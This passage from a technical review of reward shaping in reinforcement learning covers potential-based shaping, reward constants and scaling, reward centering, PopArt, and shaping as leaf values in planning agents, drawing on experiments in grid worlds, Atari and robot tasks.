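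They also tried shifts with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step on which it keeps a pole upright, shifts of zero or below made learning faster than without shaping, and positive shifts ruined learning. In Mountain Car, where the reward is −1 for every step until a car gets out of a valley, the agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies. In both tasks, the good shifts lie on the side the formula predicts. An exact match isn't possible with a network because its estimates for states it has never visited drift during training.

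No shift can fix potentials that change only slightly between steps. If the potential is positive and rises by δ, the shaping reward is γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s), which is negative whenever δ is below (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, the agent loses reward on every forward step that raises the potential by less than about 0.005. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal so that, with the right shift, the same minimum improvement is enough in every state.

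### What theory says about learning time

A learner in a task with sparse rewards has to reach the goal once and then work out which of its actions led there. The 2025 thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* separates these two problems in a chain of states. An agent with only the original reward takes time exponential in the length of the chain. A bonus for unfamiliar states reduces this to quadratic time. Shaping that the agent learns from its own experience, which is not strictly potential-based, gives it the optimal policy immediately after its first success but doesn't help it reach the goal the first time. An agent with both the bonus and the shaping takes linear time.

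A potential that the designer supplies in advance can also help with finding the goal. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, measured this help by regret, the total value an agent loses over T runs by not acting optimally from the start. They began with an algorithm that adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions, and gave it a rough guess Ṽ of the optimal values, with V* ≤ βṼ in every state for some number β. The algorithm uses the guess to scale its bonuses and never lets a value estimate exceed βṼ. If even this upper limit shows that an action is worse than the best one, the algorithm soon stops trying it. It then also stops visiting all states that it can reach only through such actions. Up to logarithms, the main term of the regret is at most proportional to

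H · β · Ṽ_max · √(N · A · T)

where H is the length of a run, Ṽ_max the largest guess, A the number of actions and N the number of states that remain. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the guess rules out the wrong half, N is half the number of states, which lowers this term by about 30%.

In simulations, the gain from shaping was large in a corridor with a long useless branch and much smaller in one where all exploration led the same way. Less accurate guesses slowed learning considerably in corridors but hardly at all in an open grid, which has many routes to the goal.

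These bounds do not carry over directly to potential-based shaping. Gupta and colleagues never add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, and Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't apply because capping the estimates uses their absolute size. The bounds show what a learner can gain from approximate knowledge of V* if its algorithm uses that knowledge well. They also assume that the knowledge is supplied. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Halconruy, 2025) studies how an agent could learn it.

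In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a quantity that predicts how long standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms take to learn. They computed full tables of states and transitions for 155 deterministic environments, including Atari games. In 104 of these, an agent acts optimally if it always takes the action that would have the highest value if it acted at random afterwards. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

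The effective horizon H extends this idea. It is roughly how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively before it can judge the rest by random play. A simple algorithm that searches this way needs T²A^H steps to learn a task of length T with A actions. H is about T when only one sequence of actions earns a reward, but it hardly grows with T when every correct action earns 1. Laidlaw and colleagues describe potential-based shaping as a way to turn the first kind of task into the second.

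The test of this prediction used 77 shaped versions of 33 small grid worlds, with potentials such as minus the distance to the goal or the number of open doors. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. A simpler measure, which ignores all rewards beyond a fixed window, reached 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN, so neither measure predicted the change well for both algorithms. The comparison also leaves out every task that an algorithm failed to learn either with shaping or without it, which excludes the cases where shaping mattered most.

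This explanation has another problem. The effective horizon compares the complete returns of random runs from the same state. If the potential is 0 wherever a run can end, shaping changes all these returns by the same −Φ(s), and the effective horizon does not change. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula does not set the potential to 0 at the last step, and a potential that counts open doors is usually not 0 there. The changes they predicted must therefore come mainly from the potential left over at the end of a run. PPO and DQN can respond to shaping even when nothing is left over, because they learn from the next few rewards and their own estimate of the rest rather than from complete returns.

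### A controlled comparison of potentials

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how PPO responds to different potentials in 160 training runs, changing only the reward and the size of the agent's view. They fixed the main comparisons and statistical tests in advance. The agent has to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one, through the single opening in a line of wall (SimpleCrossing) or lava (LavaCrossing). Touching the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. The layout changes with every episode. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, which is lower the longer the agent takes, and an episode stops after 324 steps. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 part of the grid.

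The two main potentials are each equal to minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. One measures the distance in a straight line and the other along the shortest path around walls and lava. Both are 0 at the goal and in lava. A third reward, which is not potential-based, adds a bonus whenever the straight-line potential rises and subtracts nothing when it falls. The table shows the area under the learning curve, which is the average success rate over all of training, for ten runs in each case.

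| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Non-potential bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |

In LavaCrossing, the agent without shaping mostly failed because it could not find the opening, and in 88% of its timed-out runs it never crossed the line. The shortest-path potential leads it through the opening, while the straight-line potential often leads it towards the lava. The shortest-path potential improved on no shaping, but the difference was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference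 in LavaCrossing, but it slowed learning in SimpleCrossing with the smaller view (p = 0.002).

A designer who can compute the shortest path has already solved most of the navigation problem. The result for this potential is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a designer should expect in a new task.

**Deaths in lava.** Since both potentials are negative and lava has a potential of 0, stepping into lava earns a positive shaping reward of −Φ(s). With the straight-line potential, this reward is 0.5 halfway to the goal, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The shaping theorem still holds, so dying is never optimal, but early in training the agent responds to the immediate reward. With the larger view, the share of runs in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava was 22.5% without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential.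 With the smaller view, the shares were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. Lowering the potential of cells next to lava didn't speed up learning. The only opening is in the same line as the lava, so this change may also have discouraged the agent from using it.

None of the 20 runs with the non-potential bonus learned the task, although the bonus contains the same distance information as the straight-line potential. Almost every run ended with the agent moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Doing this for ever has a discounted value of about 2, as much as the agent could get from reaching the goal.

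**Runs that got stuck.** Three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential in SimpleCrossing with the smaller view also went round in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the part of the shaping reward that remains when the agent makes no progress. They split the shaping reward into two parts:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s')

The first part rewards progress. The second is positive when the potential is negative, so with γ = 0.99 the agent earns 0.01 per step at the starting distance even if it only turns on the spot. Without discounting, this can add up to about 3.24 over a run that times out, but only about 0.1 over a successful 20-step run. In the three failed runs, timing out earned more in total than reaching the goal (2.51 to 2.77 against 2.11 to 2.14).

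They tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential of all non-terminal states, which turns the reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, even though timing out now brought a larger penalty than reaching the goal. All ten runs without shaping had learned. The per-step reward therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown. The critic may be unable to estimate V − Φ from such a small view, since Φ depends on the agent's position in the whole grid. Another possible cause is the automatic reward rescaling in their PPO setup, which changes the size of the shaping signal.

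They had also expected shaping to help more when the agent sees less, but found no evidence of this. The study's main limits are its two small tasks, ten runs per condition and a single PPO configuration that they did not tune for each reward. The potentials also use a map that the agent never sees. No run gave the agent this information without shaping, so it is hard to separate the benefit of the information from the benefit of shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose the test with the shifted potential after seeing the earlier results and treat it as exploratory. They also kept the usual potential at the time limit instead of setting it to 0, but discounting reduces the remainder to at most about 0.04.

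Other experiments with potential-based shaping also had mixed results. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim et al., 2023) found that it barely sped up the training of a humanoid robot compared with ordinary shaping bonuses. However, the results depended much less on the size of the bonuses, which left less to tune. In *RECREG* (2026), which used a grid world with safety rules, an automatically generated potential made one algorithm settle on a suboptimal policy. Another algorithm learned only to stay safe and earned no reward.

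### Potentials from learned models

Some recent systems use a model to supply the potential. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model score the agent's progress and use the score as Φ. They argue that wrong scores can at worst slow learning, because the optimal policies stay the same. In a three-state task, the best policy stayed the same even with potentials up to 20 times as large as the rewards. They did not measure learning speed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's stuck runs show that a learner can fail to find the optimal policy within its training budget even with an accurate potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that also processes images and keeps improving the potential during training.

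The potential can also come from the agent's own value estimates. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set Φ(s) = ηV(s), where V is the agent's current estimate of the optimal value and η is a number the designer chooses. This potential changes whenever the estimate does. They prove that no fixed potential leads to the same updates, so Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't apply.

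For an agent that learns only state values, a little algebra shows what this does. The error in each update becomes

r + γηV(s') − ηV(s) + γV(s') − V(s) = (1 + η)[ r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − V(s) ]

This is the usual error with the reward divided by 1 + η and the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η. With η = 2, the agent learns three times as fast from rewards a third as large. For action values, the best value in each state at convergence is 1/(1 + η) of its original size, but the differences between actions keep their full size, so they make up a larger share of what the network has to represent.

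Adamczyk and colleagues tested the method with DQN on 40 Atari games, with five runs for each game and setting. The score improved by more than 10% in 21 games, including five where it more than doubled, and fell in six. The median score across all games rose from 45% to 60% of human level. For the game-by-game results, they picked the best of six values of η for each game and compared it with a single baseline, so some of these gains are probably luck, the same winner's curse that Metoyer found in reward search. They also did no separate runs that only raise the learning rate and shrink the rewards, which makes it hard to know how much of the improvement is due to shaping.

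The convergence proof covers values of η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The Atari experiments used a γ of 0.99, which makes the upper limit about 0.005. The smallest positive value tested was 0.5 and the best was around 2, so the proof covers none of the settings that worked. Even in a small grid world with a table of values, learning was fastest at about three times the proven limit.

Bahrpeyma warns of a feedback loop in such methods, because the agent learns its values from rewards that depend on those same values. Bahrpeyma suggests a possible safeguard, which is to compute the potential from a target network, a copy of the value network that changes more slowly. In experiments by Adamczyk and colleagues, however, the potential worked much better when it came from the network being trained, although they had expected the target network to help.

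## Adding a constant to the reward and rescaling it

In a task that never ends, multiplying the reward by a positive number k and adding a constant c changes every optimal action value Q* to kQ* + c/(1 − γ), so the best action in each state stays the same. The change can still affect how an agent learns. If the task can end, adding the constant can also change which policy is optimal.

### Constants in tasks that never end

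Shaping with the same potential Φ in every state adds γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ to each reward. This equals c when Φ = −c/(1 − γ), so adding a constant c is a case of potential-based shaping, and Wiewiora's equivalence applies. A Q-learner whose table starts at zero acts under R + c just as it would under R with every entry starting at −c/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, adding 0.1 to every reward is the same as starting the table at −10, and subtracting 0.1 is the same as starting it at +10. A positive constant therefore makes the starting values pessimistic, so the learner tends to repeat the first action it tries, while a negative constant makes them optimistic, so it keeps trying others.

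*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended this argument to neural networks, whose value estimates usually start near 0. The paper tested positive and negative constants, with ten runs for each setting.

Adding a positive constant to the reward improved two standard offline learning algorithms, and adding a negative one made them worse. In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything itself. The main danger is overrating actions that are missing from the log, and pessimism counteracts this.

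Negative constants helped with exploration. Sun and colleagues combined DQN with a popular bonus for unfamiliar states. The bonus starts at about 1 everywhere, so at first it acts like a positive constant. In Mountain Car and four small grid worlds, DQN did worse with this bonus than without it. When they subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never positive, DQN with the bonus did better than plain DQN.

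*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) points out, however, that a network that starts with optimistically high values may no longer assign them to new states by the time the agent reaches those states. It recommends adding a separate bonus for rarely tried actions to the network's estimates.

### Constants in tasks that can end

Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, all other rewards are 0, and γ = 0.99. The designer then adds 0.1 to every reward. Entering the goal now gives a return of 1.1, but avoiding it forever gives 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. The same happens for any added constant above (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 here and about 0.11 in the four-cell corridor, where γ was 0.9.

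The potential −c/(1 − γ) no longer produces the same rewards because it has to be 0 at the end of a run. Shaping with this potential would add c to every ordinary step and c/(1 − γ) to the last one, but the designer has added only c to the last one. The difference is cγ/(1 − γ). For a Q-learner, adding c to every reward therefore has two effects:

- it lowers the starting values by c/(1 − γ), as before;
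- it lowers the reward for ending the run by cγ/(1 − γ), however the run ends.

With c = 0.1, the second effect is a penalty of 9.9 for finishing, which is far more than the goal is worth, and with c = −0.1 it becomes a bonus of the same size.

If the only way to finish is to reach a single goal, this bonus just makes the goal more valuable, and the optimal policy stays the same. Penalizing every step then makes the starting values optimistic with no downside. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that such a penalty makes Q-learning tractable in these tasks, just as high starting values do.

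A run that can also end in failure is different. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away, lava is one step away, and each step gives a reward of −0.1. Walking to the goal gives a return of about −1.0 and jumping into the lava gives −0.1, so the agent should jump.

This makes some of Sun and colleagues' offline results harder to interpret. One of their tasks was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run normally ends when it falls. Adding a positive constant also rewards the robot for staying upright, so pessimism may not be the only reason the constant helped.

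Constants are harmless when every run has the same fixed length, since each policy then gains the same amount.

### The Fish-or-Bait experiment

Sorg compared how much a designer can gain by choosing the best constant, and how much more by choosing freely among all rewards, in a 6-by-6 grid world with barriers. One corner has an endless supply of worms and another an endless supply of fish. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a worm (it can carry only one) and eat. At the worm corner, eating always gives it a worm. At the fish corner, it gets a fish only if it is carrying a worm as bait. If it tries to eat anywhere else, it eats the worm it is carrying.

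The agent is satiated for one step after eating a fish, hungry for one step after eating a worm, and famished the rest of the time. It observes its position, its level of hunger and whether it is carrying a worm. The designer reward is 1 for a fish, 0.04 for a worm and 0 otherwise. The designer score is the undiscounted sum of these rewards over the agent's life. Sorg varied the length of the agent's life, called the horizon, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

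The agent was a Q-learner with a table starting at zero, a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.1 and a random action on 10% of steps. For each horizon, Sorg searched for the best agent reward in two sets:

- The first set contained the designer reward plus a constant c between −1 and 1, which gives 1 + c for a fish, 0.04 + c for a worm and c otherwise.
- The second contained every combination of rewards for the three hunger levels, with 39 possible values between −1 and 1 for each, or about 59,000 combinations.

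Eating worms is easy to learn, because the agent only has to find the worms and stay there. Fishing is much more valuable, but the agent has to carry a worm past the barriers without eating it, which took about 12,000 steps to learn even with a good reward. Learning to fish is therefore worthwhile only if the agent has enough time left to fish afterwards.

The agent switched from worms to fish at a horizon of 26,000 with the best reward from the full set, but only at about 40,000 with the best constant. The full set gave a higher score at every horizon. The difference was small up to 25,000 steps, then rose sharply and settled at about 450 beyond 40,000, where scores were in the thousands.

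The best rewards in the full set often had little in common with the designer's preferences:

| Horizon | Reward for a worm | Reward for a fish | Main food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | small, positive | 0 | worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | large, positive | large, negative | worms |
| 26,000 and above | large, negative | large, positive | fish |

At middle horizons, the agent has time to learn to fish but not to profit from it. The best reward therefore punishes it for eating fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. At longer horizons, the penalty for worms keeps the agent from eating its bait.

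The best constant also changed at about 40,000 steps, taking the total reward for a worm, 0.04 + c, from slightly positive to slightly negative. The equivalence with starting values explains why the sign matters. Eating a worm on every step for ever is worth 0.04/(1 − 0.99) = 4 under the designer reward, and adding c is like starting the table at −100c. If c is below −0.04, the table starts above 4, so eating worms is worth less than the agent's initial estimate and it keeps exploring. The agent tends to stay if c is above −0.04, because eating worms is then worth more than that estimate.

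Adding a constant cannot do more than this, because the reward for a worm stays 0.04 higher than the reward for nothing. The other rewards in the full set can make eating the bait worse than going hungry.

The best reward also depended on how the agent explored. The more often it acted at random, the more often it ate its bait by accident, and the longer the horizon had to be before fishing was worthwhile. These results come from a single small environment that suits the argument well. At short horizons, where the differences were small, some of the full set's advantage may also be due to luck, since it had so many candidates to choose from.

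### Large constants and reward centering

The constants in these experiments were small. A large constant of either sign causes a different problem, because the learner has to learn the constant before it can detect the differences between actions.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states in which one step earns 3 and the other two earn nothing, so the average reward is 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. All three values share a common part of 100, which is the average reward divided by 1 − γ. The states differ only in the remainders, 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, which a small percentage error in the common part can hide. Adding c to the reward raises the common part by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the remainders unchanged.

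Reward centering removes the common part by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward, R̄, from every reward. In the version that Naik and colleagues recommend, the learner updates R̄ after each step with the same error that it uses for its values:

δ = r − R̄ + γ max Q(s', b) − Q(s, a)

The update adds αδ to the entry for s and a, and ηαδ to R̄, where η is a small positive number. Centering stores most of the entries' common level in one shared number, R̄, so a tabular learner doesn't have to raise every entry separately to that level, as it would without centering.

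They tested this on a queue in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8. Adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to all rewards substantially changed the performance of ordinary Q-learning but made little difference with centering. At γ = 0.999, the typical learned value was about 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. Because centering cancels any added constant, it also removes the optimism that a designer might have wanted to create by adding a negative one.

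Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, measured the damage on a larger scale, using 15 simulated robot tasks and four deep learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO). None of the tasks ended. In some, a robot that fell went back to the start and received a penalty, but its later rewards still counted, so a constant could not change which policy was best.

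They added 100 to every reward, trained the agents for 3 million steps, and subtracted the 100 before comparing scores. Performance fell in almost all of the 60 combinations, and in about a dozen the agent ended up worse than one acting at random. The table shows the change in four of the tasks as a percentage of the original agent's advantage over random behaviour, so −100% means the agent performed the same as one acting at random.

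| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −93% | −96% | −55% | −70% |
| Hopper | −54% | −70% | −21% | −28% |
| Walker2d | −50% | −69% | −44% | −44% |
| Humanoid | −106% | −132% | −114% | −46% |

With γ = 0.99, adding 100 to every reward raises all true values by 10,000, but the value network starts near 0. Subtracting 100 had similar effects, even though it makes the agent optimistic. The sign of the constant therefore seems to matter only when the constant is small enough for the network to learn quickly. The shifts that Sun and colleagues found useful were between 0.5 and 1.5 in size.

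Centering made all four algorithms insensitive to the constant. It also helped without an added constant, since most tasks have a nonzero average reward. The average improvement over the 15 tasks was 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. SAC's average comes mostly from one swimming task, where performance rose more than twentyfold, and is about 7% over the other 14 tasks. Wan and colleagues also reported results for the best setting they tried, and in most tasks they tried more settings with centering than without, which tilts the comparison somewhat towards centering.

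Centering is unsuitable for tasks that can end. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the average reward is −1, and subtracting it makes every reward 0. Naik and colleagues point out that all policies are then equally good.

In such tasks the designer can change the starting values instead. The Atari game Skiing gives a large negative reward on every step. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) found in *Return-based Scaling* that an agent could need 500 million frames before its average value estimate was accurate. When they initialized the network's output to the average return from early play, this delay disappeared and the agent reached human level in under 2 billion frames. This was a preliminary test with three runs, but the method is safe in any task because it doesn't change the reward.

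### Multiplying the reward by a positive number

For a Q-learner that starts at zero and takes the action with the highest value, except for occasional random actions, scaling makes no difference at all. Suppose one learner receives the reward r and another receives kr, and so far each entry in the second table is k times the corresponding entry in the first. The second learner's next error is

kr + γ max kQ(s', b) − kQ(s, a) = k[ r + γ max Q(s', b) − Q(s, a) ]

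This is k times the first learner's error, so the second table remains k times the first. Both tables start at zero, so the relation holds from the beginning. In each state, the same entries are highest in both tables, so the two learners act with identical probabilities throughout. R and kR are therefore behaviour-equivalent for this agent. This is also why Sorg could limit the rewards in the Fish-or-Bait experiment to values between −1 and 1, setting aside the coarseness of the grid of values.

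If the table starts at a nonzero number Q₀, scaling changes the learner's optimism. Learning from kR with a start at Q₀ is the same as learning from R with a start at Q₀/k. Together with the result for constants, this means that a learner that starts at zero and receives kR + c in a task that never ends acts as if it received R and started at −c/(k(1 − γ)), so c and k affect its behavior only through the ratio c/k.

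Many agents compare the values of actions with some fixed number, and for them scaling the reward is the same as changing that number.

A softmax agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's value and the temperature T determines how random the agent is. Multiplying the reward by k changes this to exp(kQ/T), which is the same as dividing the temperature by k. If two actions have values of 1 and 0.9 and T is 0.1, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. Making the reward ten times as large raises this to more than 99.9%, and making it a tenth as large lowers it to 52%.

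**Entropy regularisation.** SAC adds a bonus κH to the reward for each step, where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. With a scaled reward, the agent maximises the discounted sum of

kr + κH = k[ r + (κ/k)H ]

so it behaves as if it had the original reward and an entropy coefficient of κ/k. Here scaling changes the policy that the agent is trying to reach, and not only its path there. With a small k, even an agent with unlimited time will act quite randomly. In its usual form for robot control, SAC adjusts κ during training to keep the entropy near a target. If this adjustment works perfectly, κ grows in proportion to k and the effect disappears. In their Atari experiments, Wan and colleagues kept κ fixed at 0.2, so there the scale of the reward mattered.

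**UCT.** This planning algorithm simulates many possible futures and decides which action to try next by maximising

Q(s, a) + C √(ln N / n)

where Q(s, a) is the average return from action a so far, N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times it has tried a, and C is an exploration constant. Scaling the reward by k has the same effect as dividing C by k. Suppose one action has averaged 0.6 over ten tries and another 0.5 over five, and C is 1. Their totals are 1.12 and 1.24, so UCT tries the second action. With a reward ten times as large, the totals are 6.52 and 5.74, and it tries the first one again.

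### Scaling and the step size of neural networks

The proof for tables fails for neural networks, partly because a new network's value estimates are not exactly zero. Schaul and colleagues put the random variation in these estimates at about 0.01, which at first hides true values that are much smaller.

Another reason is that scaling affects the layers of a network differently. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) write the network's output as W·h(x), where W contains the weights of the last layer and h(x) is the output of the layers below. Plain gradient descent changes W in proportion to the error, so doubling the rewards doubles these updates, which is appropriate because W also has to become twice as large. The updates to the lower layers are proportional to the error times W. Once W has adapted to the larger rewards, both factors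 have doubled and these updates are four times as large, although the lower layers do not need to change any faster.

No single change of learning rate can correct both. Sun and colleagues show that dividing the learning rate by k cancels the effect of scaling on one kind of policy update, but their result takes the values as given and does not cover the network that learns them. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that it is hard to train one agent on many tasks with the same settings because update size depends on returns.

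Modern optimisers reduce the problem. Adam, the most common one, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a constant factor in the gradients almost cancels out. Schaul and colleagues tested a method that divides all errors by an estimate of their typical size. On 57 Atari games, it made no meaningful difference to an agent with a single value estimate, they think mainly because Adam already compensated for most of the differences in scale.

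The method sharply improved performance when one network had to learn ten value estimates at once, one for each combination of five discount factors and two versions of the reward. The training errors for different discount factors typically differed by a factor of about 100, and the largest errors dominated the training of the shared layers. Without rescaling, the agent with ten estimates was hardly better than the agent with one. Only one agent was trained per game, but the pattern held for both the mean and the median score across games.

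### Reward clipping and adaptive normalisation

DQN uses the same settings for all Atari games, whose rewards range from 1 to many thousands, so it clips every reward to lie between −1 and 1. This is harmless in Pong, where no reward is larger than 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points and eating a pellet far fewer, but after clipping both are worth 1. Unlike scaling, clipping can change the optimal policy, because the agent now maximises how often it scores rather than how many points it earns.

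PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues proposed as a replacement, keeps the original reward and normalises the network's learning targets. It tracks the targets' mean μ and standard deviation σ, and trains the network to predict (target − μ)/σ. To get the agent's value estimate, it multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ.

Changing μ and σ would alter all the agent's value estimates, so PopArt adjusts the network's last layer at the same time to cancel the effect. If the network outputs 2 with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the value estimate is 2. If μ then becomes 5 and σ becomes 10, PopArt changes the last layer so that it outputs −0.3, and the estimate is still 10 × (−0.3) + 5 = 2. Normalisation therefore changes how fast the agent learns, but not the reward it maximises.

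On 57 Atari games, the typical size of the gradients varied from game to game by a factor of more than a million with the original rewards, and by a factor of almost 10,000 with clipped rewards. With PopArt, it varied by a factor of less than 100 across 95% of the games. The scores were similar overall. PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games, with a median difference of +0.4% and a mean difference of +34%.

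The results for individual games changed much more. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with PopArt learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level, while the agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved. Shooting at everything was safer and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore anything more than about a dozen seconds ahead. In Time Pilot, clipping thus distorted the designer reward but raised the designer score, because it happened to compensate for the agent's short horizon.

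PopArt made a much larger difference when a single agent had to learn all the games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that the agent with PopArt reached a median score of 110% of human level with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. Without PopArt, it reached barely 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped rewards. Comparison with a control agent that had separate value estimates for each game but no normalisation confirmed that the gain came from the rescaling.

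Later Atari agents mostly compress the learning targets with a squashing function instead. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this worked significantly better than PopArt on Atari and that large agents such as Agent57 adopted it. The function grows roughly like a square root, so large values still count for more than small ones. But when outcomes are random, the agent averages the compressed values, which can change its preferences. For example, it will prefer a guaranteed return of 100 to an even chance of 250 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 125.

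Normalisation that adapts quickly can also be unstable. In the game Asterix, the score counter goes back to zero when it reaches a million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. In Schaul and colleagues' experiments, PopArt's estimate of the scale jumped after these resets and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. Their own method, which estimates the scale from all the data since the start of training, remained stable.

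## Shaping and limited lookahead in planning agents

A planning agent has no table of values to start from. In each state it plans ahead with its model, takes the first step of the best path and then plans again. If it looks H steps ahead, it judges each path by the truncated return

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1}

and ignores everything later. H is its planning horizon. An exact planner considers every action and every possible outcome over these H steps and computes true averages, so the horizon is its only limitation.

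Chess programs have the same problem, because they cannot search to the end of the game. Claude Shannon described the usual remedy in 1950. The program estimates how good the position is at the end of each line of play and adds this estimate to the score. The last state of a planned path is a leaf of the planning tree, so the estimate L(s) is a leaf value. A planner with leaf values maximises the average of

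U + γᴴL(s_H)

where U is the truncated return and s_H the last state of the path.

### Shaping as a leaf value

Sorg proved that, for such a planner, potential-based shaping and leaf values are the same thing. The proof builds on work by Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who had adapted shaping to agents that learn a model. As in the proof that shaping is safe, all the potentials along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_H cancel except the first and the last, so the shaped truncated return is

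U' = U + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

All the paths the planner compares start in its current state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for all of them and cannot affect the choice. The planner therefore ranks the paths by the original truncated return with Φ as the leaf value. The equation holds for each path, so it also holds for averages over random outcomes. If the run ends within the horizon, the potential there is 0, so the leaf value is also 0.

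The term γᴴΦ(s_H) approaches zero as the horizon H goes to infinity, but most of the final potential Φ(s_H) remains when H is short. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the term is still 90% of Φ(s_H).

UCT behaves the same way under shaping as it does with leaf values. At any state s in its tree, shaping lowers the average return of every action by the same Φ(s) compared with leaf values, and the exploration term doesn't depend on rewards. Equal returns don't guarantee this for every planning algorithm. One that discards actions whose value falls below a fixed number could behave differently, just as some learners do when all their values shift.

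### A one-step planner in the four-cell corridor

A planner with a horizon of 1 simply takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Suppose it tosses a coin when actions tie. In the four-cell corridor, the three rewards that share an optimal policy lead it to behave in three different ways:

- Under the original reward, both actions earn 0 in cells 1 to 3, so it wanders until it happens to reach cell 4 and then enters the goal.
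- With Φ = V*, stepping back always earns less than stepping forward, so it walks straight to the goal.
- With Φ = −V*, stepping back earns more than stepping forward in cells 1 to 3. From any of these it retreats to cell 1 and stays there for ever. Only if it starts in cell 4 does it enter the goal.

The designer scores starting from cell 1 are 0.39, 0.73 and 0. The table shows the average number of steps the planner takes from cell 1 to the goal as its horizon grows.

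| Planning horizon | Original reward | Shaped with Φ = V* | Shaped with Φ = −V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 4 | never arrives |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | never arrives |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The leaf values explain the last column. With Φ = −V*, a planner that cannot reach the goal within its horizon prefers paths that end as far from the goal as possible. With a horizon of 2, stepping forward from cell 1 and back again ends in the same place as standing still twice, so the planner breaks the tie at random. If it steps forward, it goes back on the next step. With a horizon of 3, the same random tie-breaking eventually takes it to cell 2, where the goal is within its horizon. With a horizon of 4, the goal is within its horizon from every cell, and the difference between the three rewards disappears.

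Unlike a Q-learner that starts with bad values, the planner never corrects a bad potential, so it makes the same mistake each time it returns to the same state.

### How good the potential has to be

With Φ = V*, the planner is optimal at any horizon. For H = 1, it maximises E[R(s, a, s') + γV*(s')], which is Q*(s, a) by definition, and each further step of lookahead applies the same equation again.

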